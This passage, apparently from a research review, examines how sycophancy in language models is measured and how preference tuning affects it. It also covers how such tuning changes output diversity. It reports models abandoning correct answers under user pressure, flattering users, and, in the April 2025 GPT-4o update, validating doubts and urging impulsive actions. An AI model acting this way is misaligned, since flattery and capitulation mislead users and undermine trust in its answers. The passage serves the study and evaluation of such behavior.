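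When researchers write the model's first answer, the model may have to defend a verdict it never favored, so its firmness can be negative from the start. Giving up such a verdict is different from abandoning its own correct answer, which is what Yao and colleagues measured. Subtracting the neutral condition helps, but it doesn't make the two tests equivalent.

Tests of sycophancy may also be better separated by whether the user names an answer than by when the user gives an opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) through which a user's opinion affects the answer. In the tuned Llama 3.1 model, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same whether a user named a wrong answer before or after the model had answered.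 When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten were the same. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used for objections, likewise attributes most of the reported difference between early and late objections to whether they named an answer.

But timing matters too, at least for tuned models in chat format. Yao and colleagues placed the same sentence before or after the answer and found far more flips when it came after. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten most influential early heads for a named opinion were the same in the Llama base model, which was tested in plain text. Tuning more than doubled the effect of the strongest heads. So tuning probably strengthened a response to named answers that the base model already had, which fits the idea that deference begins in base training.

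The evidence is much better for the single-turn part of the reconciliation than for the conversational part. To test the conversational part properly, researchers would have to run the two-turn test on the same base models in plain text and in chat format, challenge each model on a correct answer it gave itself, subtract the effect of a neutral reply, and compare the results at equal firmness. None of these studies did all of that, so it's unclear how much capitulation post-training adds and how much the chat template hides in base models.

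Even a stable average wouldn't show that post-training had left the behavior unchanged, because two models can have similar flip rates and give way on quite different questions. Huang and Cai found that base models poorly predicted which questions a released model would give way on, once they had accounted for how it answered without pressure. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, data from its own checkpoint after preference tuning removed 85 percent of the remaining prediction error, while data from a different model tuned from the same base removed only 19 percent.

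### Sycophancy during preference tuning

Sharma and colleagues followed three forms of sycophancy while Anthropic trained its assistant Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. Feedback sycophancy is praising writing more when the user likes it. Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong author of a poem. Both rose during training. They reported no such rise in answer sycophancy, in which a user's stated belief changes the accuracy of the model's answers. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed too.

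The result also depended on how the researchers used the reward model. In a second experiment, they sampled up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. Sampling more responses lowered both answer and mimicry sycophancy. Mimicry therefore rose when the reward model guided training and fell when it selected among finished responses, though the two experiments also started from different models. The reward model's choices were less sycophantic than unselected responses but more sycophantic than the choices of a version prompted to favor truthful responses, so whether it reduces or increases sycophancy depends on the comparison.

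Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer a theory that helps explain such mixed results. Let *p* be the probability that a model agrees with a user's false claim before RLHF, and *p′* the probability afterwards. In an idealized version of RLHF,

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over responses that agree with the user, and $m_0$ is the same average over responses that correct the user, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization. Agreement rises if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, so the direction of the change depends on which kind of response earns more reward.

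In log-odds, the formula becomes simpler:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

For a given $m_1/m_0$, RLHF adds the same amount to the log-odds of agreement whatever the starting probability, but its effect on the rate of agreement can vary widely. If $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, a model that agreed 50 percent of the time will agree 67 percent of the time, while one that agreed 2 percent of the time will agree 3.9 percent of the time. The measured effect of RLHF, like a flip rate, therefore depends on how sure the model was beforehand.

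Whether agreement rises or falls can also depend on the strength of optimization. Suppose every correcting response gets a reward of 1, while 99 percent of agreeing responses get 0 and the rest get 10. Correcting responses have a higher average reward, so weak optimization (β = 0.1) reduces agreement. At β = 1, the few agreeing responses with a reward of 10 raise $m_1$ to about 221, compared with 2.7 for $m_0$, and agreement rises sharply.

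To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in a set where the user had made a mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses higher average scores on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Average sycophancy over all prompts could therefore rise or fall, depending on the mix of prompts. The researchers had instructed a model to write both kinds of response, so the gap in rewards may differ for responses that a model would produce without those instructions.

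Yang and colleagues compared three model families on three tests and found that preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. On the opinion test, SmolLM3 agreed with the user 91.8 percent of the time both before and after preference tuning. The theory allows for a small change because *p*(1 − *p*) is small when a model already agrees almost every time. But preference data that didn't favor agreement would have produced the same result, so it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

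## How the wording of a test changes measured sycophancy

A flip rate also depends on how evaluators word the user's objection, which they usually write once as a template and insert into hundreds of conversations. If two templates are meant to differ in one property but also differ in another, the comparison has a template confound because it measures the combined effect of both differences. Reanalyzing the data can't separate the two effects, since the properties always changed together. Evaluators have to write a template that changes only one of the properties and run the test again.

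### The condition missing from SycEval

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, challenged three commercial models on mathematics problems and medical questions. In some conversations the user objected after the model had answered, and in others the user proposed an answer along with the question. On the mathematics problems, the models gave way in 61.75 percent of cases when the user proposed an answer with the question and 56.52 percent when the user objected afterwards. Fanous and colleagues attributed the gap to timing. They found no significant difference on the medical questions.

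The test uses four strengths of objection. The weakest only expresses doubt, the second adds a claim of expertise, the third adds an invented justification, and the strongest adds a fake citation. At the two weakest strengths, a user who speaks after the model has answered says the answer is wrong without proposing another. A user who speaks before the model answers has nothing to object to yet, so the template has to name an answer. At those strengths, the early and late conditions therefore differ in whether the user names an answer, as well as in when the user speaks.

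In September 2026, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* supplied the missing condition. The auditors kept SycEval's late objection and added "I think the answer is X" to it. They then measured the follow rate, the share of final answers that match the one the user is pushing. For Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, it was 28.2 percent with SycEval's late objection, 77.1 percent with the new one and 44.0 percent when the user spoke first. SycEval's comparison splits into two parts:

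$$\underbrace{44.0 - 28.2}_{\text{SycEval's comparison: } +15.8} = \underbrace{(77.1 - 28.2)}_{\text{naming: } +48.9} + \underbrace{(44.0 - 77.1)}_{\text{timing: } -33.1}$$

In SycEval's comparison, Llama follows the user more often when the user speaks first. If the user names an answer in both conditions, Llama follows much less often in that order. The direction reversed in three of the five such comparisons the auditors ran. The table gives the changes in follow rate, in percentage points.

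| Model and task | SycEval's comparison | Naming alone | Timing, with naming held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +31.4 | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +15.8 | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +34.4 | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, written answers | +12.4 | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, written answers | +20.8 | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

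The written-answer tests used SycEval's own questions and all four strengths of objection. In Llama, adding a named answer raised the follow rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two weakest strengths. At the two strongest, where SycEval's late objection already named an answer, it raised the rate by only 5.9 and 4.3 points, and neither increase was significant. The effect was large only where SycEval's objection did not already name an answer, which is hard to explain unless naming causes it.

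The follow rate probably exaggerates the naming effect, though. If the user names no answer, a model that abandons its own has to choose a replacement, and it counts as following only if it picks the one the researchers had in mind. In the multiple-choice test, naming an answer raised the share of Llama's correct answers that became wrong from 29.3 to 59.2 percent, an increase of 30 points, while the follow rate rose by 49 points. This problem doesn't affect the timing comparison, because both users name an answer.

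The audit can't show how much of SycEval's 5-point gap came from naming, because that gap pools all four strengths and the audit tested small open models instead of the commercial ones. Two of the audit's three reversals also come from the same Llama model. But the published comparison can't support a conclusion about timing alone, whichever models it uses.

### Where the instruction about format goes

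Evaluators who grade answers automatically usually tell the model to answer in a set format, such as a single letter. They can put this instruction in the original question or in the user's later objection. The auditors tried both on 36 questions that two models answered correctly without pressure. In each case, the user named a wrong answer and gave an invented argument for it.

When the instruction was moved from the objection to the question, Qwen2.5-3B gave way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. Qwen2.5-3B gave way more often than Qwen3-4B in both positions, so the move widened the gap between them by 26.8 points without changing their order. That increase is significant after correcting for the paper's six main tests, but not after correcting for all 41 of its comparisons. The wording of the instruction also differed slightly between the two positions.

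Moving SycEval's request for a concise answer, without changing its wording, lowered Llama's follow rate by 5.1 points, but an equivalence test showed no meaningful change in Qwen3-4B's. The reversal was clearer in the multiple-choice data, where putting a format instruction in the question, compared with giving none, made Llama give way 13.7 points more often and Qwen3-4B 5.0 points less often. A study of two training stages could have the same problem if tuning changes how a model responds to such an instruction.

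The auditors recommend that evaluators read the conditions side by side to see whether one mentions an answer that another doesn't, and check which turn contains each instruction. They also recommend reporting changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, because a combined rate depends on how many of the model's initial answers were right.

The audit's results for Qwen2.5-3B show how that last problem can reverse a conclusion. With naming held fixed, an early suggestion produced fewer changes from right to wrong than a late one (24.6 percent against 43.5), but more from wrong to right (83.1 against 77.8). The early suggestion therefore lowers the combined rate by about 7 points if half the model's unaided answers are right, but raises it by about 3 if only 10 percent are. These rates seem to count any change in correctness, so the effect is smaller than in the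 follow rate. A base model and its tuned version often differ in accuracy, so their combined rates may differ even if they respond to pressure the same way.

### When changing an answer is right

Fanous and colleagues count changes from right to wrong answers as "regressive" sycophancy and changes from wrong to right as "progressive" sycophancy. One reason to count both is that "Are you sure?" contains no evidence, so a model that drops a wrong answer in response may be deferring just as much as one that drops a right answer. But the question may also prompt the model to find its mistake, and a user who names the correct answer has given it something useful to consider.

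The exception in the audit, the result that kept SycEval's direction, comes mostly from a model accepting corrections. In the multiple-choice test, speaking first rather than second raised Qwen3-4B's changes from wrong to right from 42.4 to 79.9 percent, but raised its changes from right to wrong only from 1.0 to 6.9 percent.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha) measures how well a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. The audit's late, named objections allow a rough version of this comparison. Llama accepted 96 percent of the correct suggestions and gave up 59 percent of its own correct answers. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 42 and 1 percent. Qwen is far less sycophantic by the second figure alone, but it also rejected most of the correct suggestions. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) similarly notes that a model that ignored everything users told it would score well on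 the paper's own measure without being useful.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted changes in a model's position by what the user added. A model should keep a supported position when the user only insists, gets upset or cites their status, and revise it when the user brings relevant new facts or reasoning. Suppose a manager says that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The missed deadline doesn't establish intent, and asking the model to take the manager's side adds no evidence. If the manager then produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the model should change its view.

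SYCON Bench counts how often a model abandons its position. To see how this method handles justified changes of position, one study applied it to 55 conversations in which the user brings valid evidence partway through, and it recorded flips in 25. The study's own judge, a language model that reads the whole conversation, passed 14 of these 25 as correct updates and failed the other 11 for faults unrelated to the flip. The judge also failed 9 conversations without a flip, because the tested model had accommodated the user without changing sides.

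The 14 out of 25 comes from conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues chose in which changing one's mind was right, so it doesn't estimate SYCON's usual error rate. In SYCON's own debates, the user repeats the same disagreement five times and never offers a valid reason to change. Counting every flip as a fault is sensible in those debates but is a mistake in conversations that contain evidence.

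They also repeated SycEval's strongest challenge on 400 questions. The number of exchanges counted as sycophantic fell from 93 when GPT-4o decided which answers were correct to 40 when a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded the same answers. Pulipaka and colleagues' judge cleared 20 of those 40 of sycophancy. The researchers read these 20 and found 9 valid corrections and 11 cases in which the model had kept a correct position but the grader had marked its reply wrong. Those 11 are measurement errors, while the 9 corrections raise a question about what sycophancy is.

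### Warmth and flattery

Many conversations have no correct answer for a model to abandon, but the model can still be sycophantic, for example by siding with a user who asks for advice about a quarrel. In ELEPHANT, a benchmark for such cases, sycophancy means excessively protecting the user's self-image. Its automatic scorers check whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct advice or accepts the user's framing of the problem. The choice of benchmark can change which model looks worst. Gemini had the highest sycophancy rate of the three models in SycEval, but a Gemini model was the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT.

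ELEPHANT counts validation as a fault partly because comforting replies can reinforce harmful assumptions and self-justifying beliefs, as *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) explains. ELEPHANT also compared models with people, and the models scored substantially higher on all five behaviors studied, according to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026). On that view, the problem is that models do these things more than a person would. User ratings wouldn't settle whether validation is a fault, because Cheng (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more, even though those replies made them more convinced that they were in the right.

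However, ELEPHANT's scorers detect whether validation is present, not whether it is appropriate. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair began with the same sympathetic sentence and reasoning, but one ended with the conclusion that the facts supported, and the other simply endorsed the user. The validation scorer flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones. The scorer for accepting the user's framing did better, flagging 10 percent of the sound replies and 88 percent of the flattering ones. But when the researchers varied the style of the replies more widely, it flagged 70 to 96 percent of the sound ones.

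They then instructed a model to write 200 replies with no sympathy, no hedging and as many challenges to the user as possible. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged only 2.5 percent of these. Pulipaka and colleagues' judge rated few of them sycophantic, but failed 56.5 percent for ignoring or misrepresenting what the user had shared. One reply told a person grieving for their fiancée's father what not to do with his emails and never mentioned the death.

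The same trade-off appeared in eight current models given a system prompt that put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight, and failures to acknowledge the user rose in all eight, significantly in five. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, while failures to acknowledge the user rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. Whether the prompt improved the model depends on whether the evaluation counts both kinds of failure. A prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth brought Gemini's sycophancy down to 24.9 percent with almost no coldness, although the researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules.

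These verdicts rest on one language model as judge, and its agreement with human labels on held-out conversations was only moderate to good (0.63 and 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Pulipaka and colleagues don't claim that the judge gives the true answer, or that ELEPHANT's scorers miss what they are designed to detect. The disagreement is about what counts as sycophancy. If post-training makes a model more considerate without changing its judgments, measured sycophancy will rise if the test counts validating replies, but not if it measures unwarranted agreement.

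### Questions, assertions and requests for reassurance

Users can phrase the same idea in very different ways. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions on debatable matters, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and reworded each as statements, beliefs and convictions. This gave 440 prompts with matched content. Two language models graded the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and related behaviors.

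Questions produced almost no sycophancy. When the user asserted something instead, scores were 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the 15-point scale. Scores rose further as the user sounded more certain, and were higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a question gives the model less to agree with or flatter. But the models became less sycophantic when they rewrote the user's assertion as a question before answering it, which worked better than telling them not to be sycophantic.

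Given these results, some of the apparent timing effect in the SycEval audit could also come from the contrast between a question and an assertion. Even with naming held fixed, the early multiple-choice template asked why X was the answer, while the late one had the user say "I think the answer is X" and tell the model it was wrong. This contrast probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since Yao and colleagues saw more flips when the same sentences came after the answer, and Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* found that models endorse a counterargument more readily when it comes as a user's follow-up.

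SyPS turns this dependence on wording into a score. Huang and colleagues took thousands of items from three ELEPHANT datasets and gave each to nine open models in eight versions. One was neutral. Others added that the user was certain, upset or in need of reassurance, that friends agreed or disagreed, or that the model should judge independently. They labeled every reply as sycophantic or not, and calculated how often two replies to the same item had different labels. If *m* of the eight replies are sycophantic, the score for that item is

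$$\text{SPSS} = \frac{m(8-m)}{28}.$$

The score is 0.25 when one of the eight replies differs from the other seven, and it reaches its maximum of about 0.57 when the replies split evenly. A model that always flatters scores 0, as does one that never flatters, so the score means little without the rate under the neutral prompt. On the advice questions, Llama-3.1-8B was sycophantic 67 percent of the time under the neutral prompt and scored 0.12, so its flattery was fairly consistent. On statements containing an unsupported assumption, Llama-3.2-3B agreed 50 percent of the time and scored 0.23. Its average rate was lower, but its replies depended more on the user's wording.

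Huang and colleagues reworded three of the cues to see whether the effects depended on particular phrases. On the statements, asking for reassurance raised agreement by 22 points in the original wording and 20 in the paraphrases, while telling the model to judge independently lowered it by 20 and 18 points. The effect of mentioning distress went from −0.8 to +1.4 points, but both figures are so close to zero that the change of sign means little.

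*SWAYed by False Premises* tested six models on questions whose wording presupposed an answer, and found that an explicit instruction against sycophancy could increase it. A developer who tests such an instruction with only one kind of prompt could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether it works.

### Asking people to rate the model

Rehani and colleagues asked people what sycophancy looks like. Across three samples, 877 participants read conversations and rated the chatbot on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery." The researchers began with 30 statements and kept eight, which fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

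In the second and third samples, half the chatbots had instructions to agree and flatter, and half to challenge the user. On the five-point scale, the flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 in one sample and 3.94 in the other, compared with 2.70 and 2.92 for those told to challenge the user. These differences are very large, at 2.3 and 1.6 standard deviations. Three language models rated 838 such conversations, and their ratings differed even more between the two kinds of chatbot. The chatbots were deliberately extreme, though, so the scale may be much less sensitive to the smaller changes between training stages.

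Two of the scale's three parts correlated with trust in opposite directions. People trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and excited ones more (0.24 and 0.25), so the overall score had almost no relation to trust. If tuning made a model more enthusiastic but less fawning, the overall score could stay the same even though both changes mattered to users. Participants also tended to see sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic, which is consistent with warmth and flattery being hard to separate.

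The scale needs no answer key, which is its main advantage for conversations about personal problems, but this also means it doesn't measure whether agreement was deserved. One of the eight statements is "Supported A's viewpoint," and two others lower the score when the chatbot disagrees or questions assumptions. A chatbot that agrees with a user who is right will therefore score as more sycophantic than one that argues needlessly.

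### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the conflict between what users like and what is good for them in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on April 24, finished the next day and started withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

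The tests before release had mostly looked good. OpenAI ran its usual evaluations of mathematics, programming, chat quality and personality, then compared the model with the existing version in a test with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model based on the user results.

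The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably favored agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is OpenAI's own explanation, without published before-and-after measurements of sycophancy, so the cause is less certain than the sequence of events.

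If the explanation is right, a larger sample wouldn't have fixed the user comparison, because the comparison measured whether users liked the model's replies, and training had already rewarded the model for replies that users liked. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block a launch over qualitative concerns even when user comparisons look good. The choice of evaluation will matter because a test that counts changed answers to mathematics problems could easily miss a model that encourages an angry user to act on impulse.

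## Diversity with and without a quality threshold

Users see only their own conversations, so a comparison like OpenAI's can't show whether a model gives everyone nearly the same reply. Evaluators test for this by sampling many replies and measuring how much they differ. They must also decide whether bad replies count toward diversity, and that decision can turn a measured loss of diversity into a gain.

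### What the measures count

The simplest diversity measures depend only on wording. A distinct n-gram score is the number of different word sequences of a given length, divided by the total number of sequences of that length. "The cat sat" and "the cat slept" contain four two-word sequences, three of them different, so the score is 0.75. Other measures are based on meaning, and effective diversity adds a quality threshold.

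| Measure | What the evaluator does | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Counts different word sequences | Paraphrases look varied |
| Embedding distance | Has a model turn each output into a vector, then averages the distances between vectors | Incoherent outputs can look varied |
| Judged difference | Asks a language model how far two outputs share themes and ideas | The judge's own tastes |
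| Executed difference | Runs programs on the same inputs and compares the results | Trivial changes to a program look like new ideas |
| Effective diversity | Counts differences only among outputs of acceptable quality | Better quality can hide a loss of variety |

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) compared diversity metrics with a language model's judgments of which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. These judgments matched people's about 81 percent of the time. Metrics based on wording worked well on good sentences but often failed on poor ones, while metrics based on content worked on both. This is a problem for using wording-based metrics to compare a tuned model with a base model, whose text is usually worse.

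Entropy isn't a reliable substitute for measuring variety of meaning, although early arguments about mode collapse used it. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that as uncertainty about the next token rises, variety of meaning rises faster in tuned models (a slope of 2.01 on a log-odds scale) than in base models (0.69). Two models with the same entropy can therefore give very different ranges of answers.

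Diversity scores also depend on which outputs the evaluator compares. If a model has a different fixed, well-written answer for each of 100 prompts, samples for the same prompt would show no diversity, but a comparison across prompts would show plenty. Samples for one prompt matter to a user who asks for ten gift ideas, while someone worried that a model writes everything in the same style would compare across prompts.

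### The 2023 findings

Evidence that RLHF itself reduces diversity came in 2023, after people had wrongly blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's narrow answers. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters to write summaries. RLHF made the summaries less varied in wording and meaning than SFT did. According to *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), the loss was smaller across prompts than among samples for a single prompt.

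In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He found that essays people wrote with help from an RLHF-tuned model resembled one another more than essays written with help from a base model. The writers may have rejected or rewritten the model's suggestions, so this result is about the effect on human writing. The baseline also differs from that of the summarization study, which started from SFT.

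A change in the SFT baseline's score can reverse the result. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. The SFT model scored 0.46 for variety of meaning, and a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, scored 0.21. When they adapted the models to news with pseudolabels (summaries that a model had written), SFT scored 0.07 and PPO 0.22. PPO appears to halve diversity in the first comparison and triple it in the second, but the reversal comes almost entirely from the drop in the SFT score.

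### Counting only usable outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) objected in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that most diversity measures ignore quality, so random tokens would score very well on them. They instead counted only outputs that are both valid and different from the rest.

The experiment used 108 programming tasks that specified a function's inputs but not what it should do. For example, a task might ask for any function that accepts a list of tuples, each containing four numbers. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without an error and returned a value on every test input, and two programs counted as different if their results differed on any input. These checks don't require another model to judge the programs, but the quality threshold is low, since a function that always returns 7 would count as valid.

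The story experiment used 100 creative-writing prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini rated the stories' quality and how similar they were to each other. The tuned models were Meta's own versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and the Tülu versions built on the same base models. The next table shows the change from base models to preference-tuned ones.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Effective diversity | +1.29 | +1.53 |
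| Difference in meaning, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −4.58 |
| Variety of wording | −0.77 | +1.34 |

The middle row uses embedding distance for programs and the judge's similarity ratings for stories. The numbers are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Here the standard deviation reflects how much scores vary between models and prompt formats, so a large *d* can come from a small change. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the score for varied wording in stories was 96.4 out of 100 for the Llama-3.1-8B base model and 98.8 for the Tülu 3 version after DPO. With two examples, the scores were 98.7 and 98.8. Judged difference changed much more, falling from 69.7 for the base model to 30.7 after DPO when the prompt had no examples.

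Effective diversity can rise while variety falls because it is the product of two shares:

$$\frac{\text{distinct valid outputs}}{\text{all outputs}} = \frac{\text{valid outputs}}{\text{all outputs}} \times \frac{\text{distinct valid outputs}}{\text{valid outputs}}$$

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid and all 8 are different. Its tuned version also writes 32, of which 28 are valid, but these include only 14 different programs. The base model scores 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.25, and the tuned model scores 0.875 × 0.5 = 0.44. The tuned model scores higher because it writes 3.5 times as many valid programs, which outweighs the halved variety among them.

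A better base model would have less to gain from tuning. If 60 percent of its programs were already valid, tuning could raise that share by a factor of 1.67 at most, which wouldn't make up for halving the variety. Newer base models already trained on instruction data may therefore show a loss of effective diversity where older ones showed a gain, even if tuning makes both equally repetitive. Shypula and colleagues included worked examples in two of their three prompt formats, which should have helped the base models write valid programs.

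The results for programs fit this account. Among valid programs, preference-tuned models repeated themselves much more than SFT models did. Preference-tuned models still had higher effective diversity because more of their programs were valid. Most of that advantage came from models trained with reinforcement learning, since the gain from DPO alone was small and not statistically significant.

### Problems with counting pairs

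Dividing by the number of valid outputs makes a model that produces more of them look more repetitive than it is, because repeats become more common as the sample grows. If two models each choose at random from the same 20 valid programs, the one with 8 valid outputs will produce 6.7 different programs on average, or 84 percent of its valid outputs. The one with 28 will produce 15.2, or 54 percent.

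Shypula and colleagues therefore compared valid programs in pairs. The expected share of pairs that differ is 95 percent for both of these imaginary models, whatever the sample size. But the formula printed in the paper's main text is flawed because it counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. It gives a pair 0 if both programs are invalid, or if both are valid and do the same thing, and 1 otherwise.

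If a model writes 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones, 256 of the 496 possible pairs contain one of each, so its diversity score is 0.52. If it then learns to avoid the errors and writes the same working program 32 times, its score falls to 0, even though it wrote only one distinct working program in both cases.

The appendix gives a different rule, under which a pair scores 0 if either program is invalid, so both of these models would correctly score 0. The printed formula is probably a slip. It should have had little effect on the results, because most of the programming experiments counted distinct programs directly, and the valid-only comparison contained no pairs that mixed valid and invalid programs. But anyone who copied the formula into their own evaluation would get wrong scores for mixed pairs.

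Even the correct pairwise measure can give a different impression from a count of distinct programs. The table applies five scores to the earlier example, assuming each of the tuned model's 14 programs appears twice.

| Score | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct valid programs, per sample | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Distinct valid programs, per valid program | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pairs, main-text formula | 0.44 | 0.96 |
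| Pairs, appendix formula | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Pairs, valid programs only | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Among valid programs, the tuned model is half as varied as the base model by the count of distinct programs, but almost as varied by the pairwise score. The pairwise score is low only when a few programs dominate the sample, and duplicates that are spread evenly barely lower it.

### How much weight quality gets

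Stories have no natural line between valid and invalid, so Shypula and colleagues used a continuous score instead. For each pair of stories, they multiplied together both quality scores and a score for how different the stories were. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned versions, prompted without worked examples, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Model | Quality | Difference between stories | Effective diversity |
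|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Tülu 3, reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| Meta's tuned version | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Since quality enters the score twice, a model that doubled its quality could lose three-quarters of its variety and keep the same score. Tülu 3 shows a similar tradeoff. From the SFT version to the reinforcement-learning version, its stories became less than half as different from one another, but effective diversity stayed about the same.

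If quality counted only once, the gain over the base model would probably shrink or disappear. Multiplying average quality by average difference gives about 22.5 for both the base model and the reinforcement-learning version. With two worked examples in the prompt, the result rises from 20 for the base model to 28 for the reinforcement-learning version, but when the two examples include reasoning, it falls from 28 to 24. These estimates are rough because a product of averages isn't the average over pairs. When quality counts twice, the same shortcut is off by about a third for some of the published scores in the table. It puts the base model too low and the reinforcement-learning version too high in all three formats, so the estimates here are unlikely to understate the gain. Counting quality twice makes sense if a user needs both stories in a pair to be good, but counting it once is easier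 to defend if the user only wants as many good stories as possible from a fixed number of attempts.

In the raw scores, the gain also depends on who did the tuning. Meta's tuned Llama-3.1-8B had lower effective diversity than its base model in all three prompt formats. At both sizes, the tuned Llama 2 models scored lower than their base models in two of the three formats. The Tülu models mostly improved on their base models, though the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored slightly lower after SFT (17.2 against 17.8) when the prompt's examples included reasoning. In the table, Meta's tuning raised judged quality by only 5 points, which did little to offset the loss of variety.

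For stories, the evidence that reinforcement learning improves on SFT is weaker than the published effect size of +2.76 suggests. Across the three formats, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 19.8, 18.8 and 19.6 after SFT and 19.0, 19.1 and 18.5 after reinforcement learning. On a separate set of ten creative-writing prompts, Shypula and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, though the improvement over base models was again significant.

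### Usable options or a range of views

A quality threshold suits someone who wants options to choose from. A person looking for story ideas doesn't benefit from incoherent ones, and a developer who needs varied test programs will throw away those that crash. These users should also care about how many samples they have to generate, so the number of distinct usable outputs per sample is close to what they need.

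The level of the threshold can still decide which model counts as more diverse. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten answers to each open-ended user request. On average, the Llama-3-8B base model's ten answers fell into 8.13 groups by meaning, and the tuned version's fell into 2.58. A reward model gave the base answers an average score of 1.28 and the tuned answers 7.62. If all of the tuned model's groups met a quality threshold, the base model would still have more qualifying groups as long as more than 32 percent of its own met it. The averages aren't enough to determine whether that many would.

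Wang and colleagues vary settings such as temperature, plot diversity against quality, and compare the resulting curves, so they don't have to choose a single quality threshold. This is fairer than comparing two models at their default settings, because raising a tuned model's temperature makes its output more varied but somewhat lower in quality. They also propose a method that switches between the base and tuned models while generating text. It improved diversity and quality together by 21.3 percent over the best alternatives they tried, so at least some of the loss of diversity at default settings was avoidable.

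A quality threshold is less suitable for measuring the range of views or styles a model expresses. A judge may score unusual styles lower, and a preference-tuned judge may favor the style that such tuning produces. The threshold would then remove the unusual outputs whose loss the evaluator wanted to measure. Shypula and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's scores are harder to interpret than program results and that models might exploit them.

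Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, explain why preference tuning can suppress minority views even when nobody regards them as low quality. Suppose a share *p* of raters prefers response *y* and the rest prefer *y′*, and that the original model finds both equally likely. In an idealized version of RLHF or DPO, the tuned model's odds are

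$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

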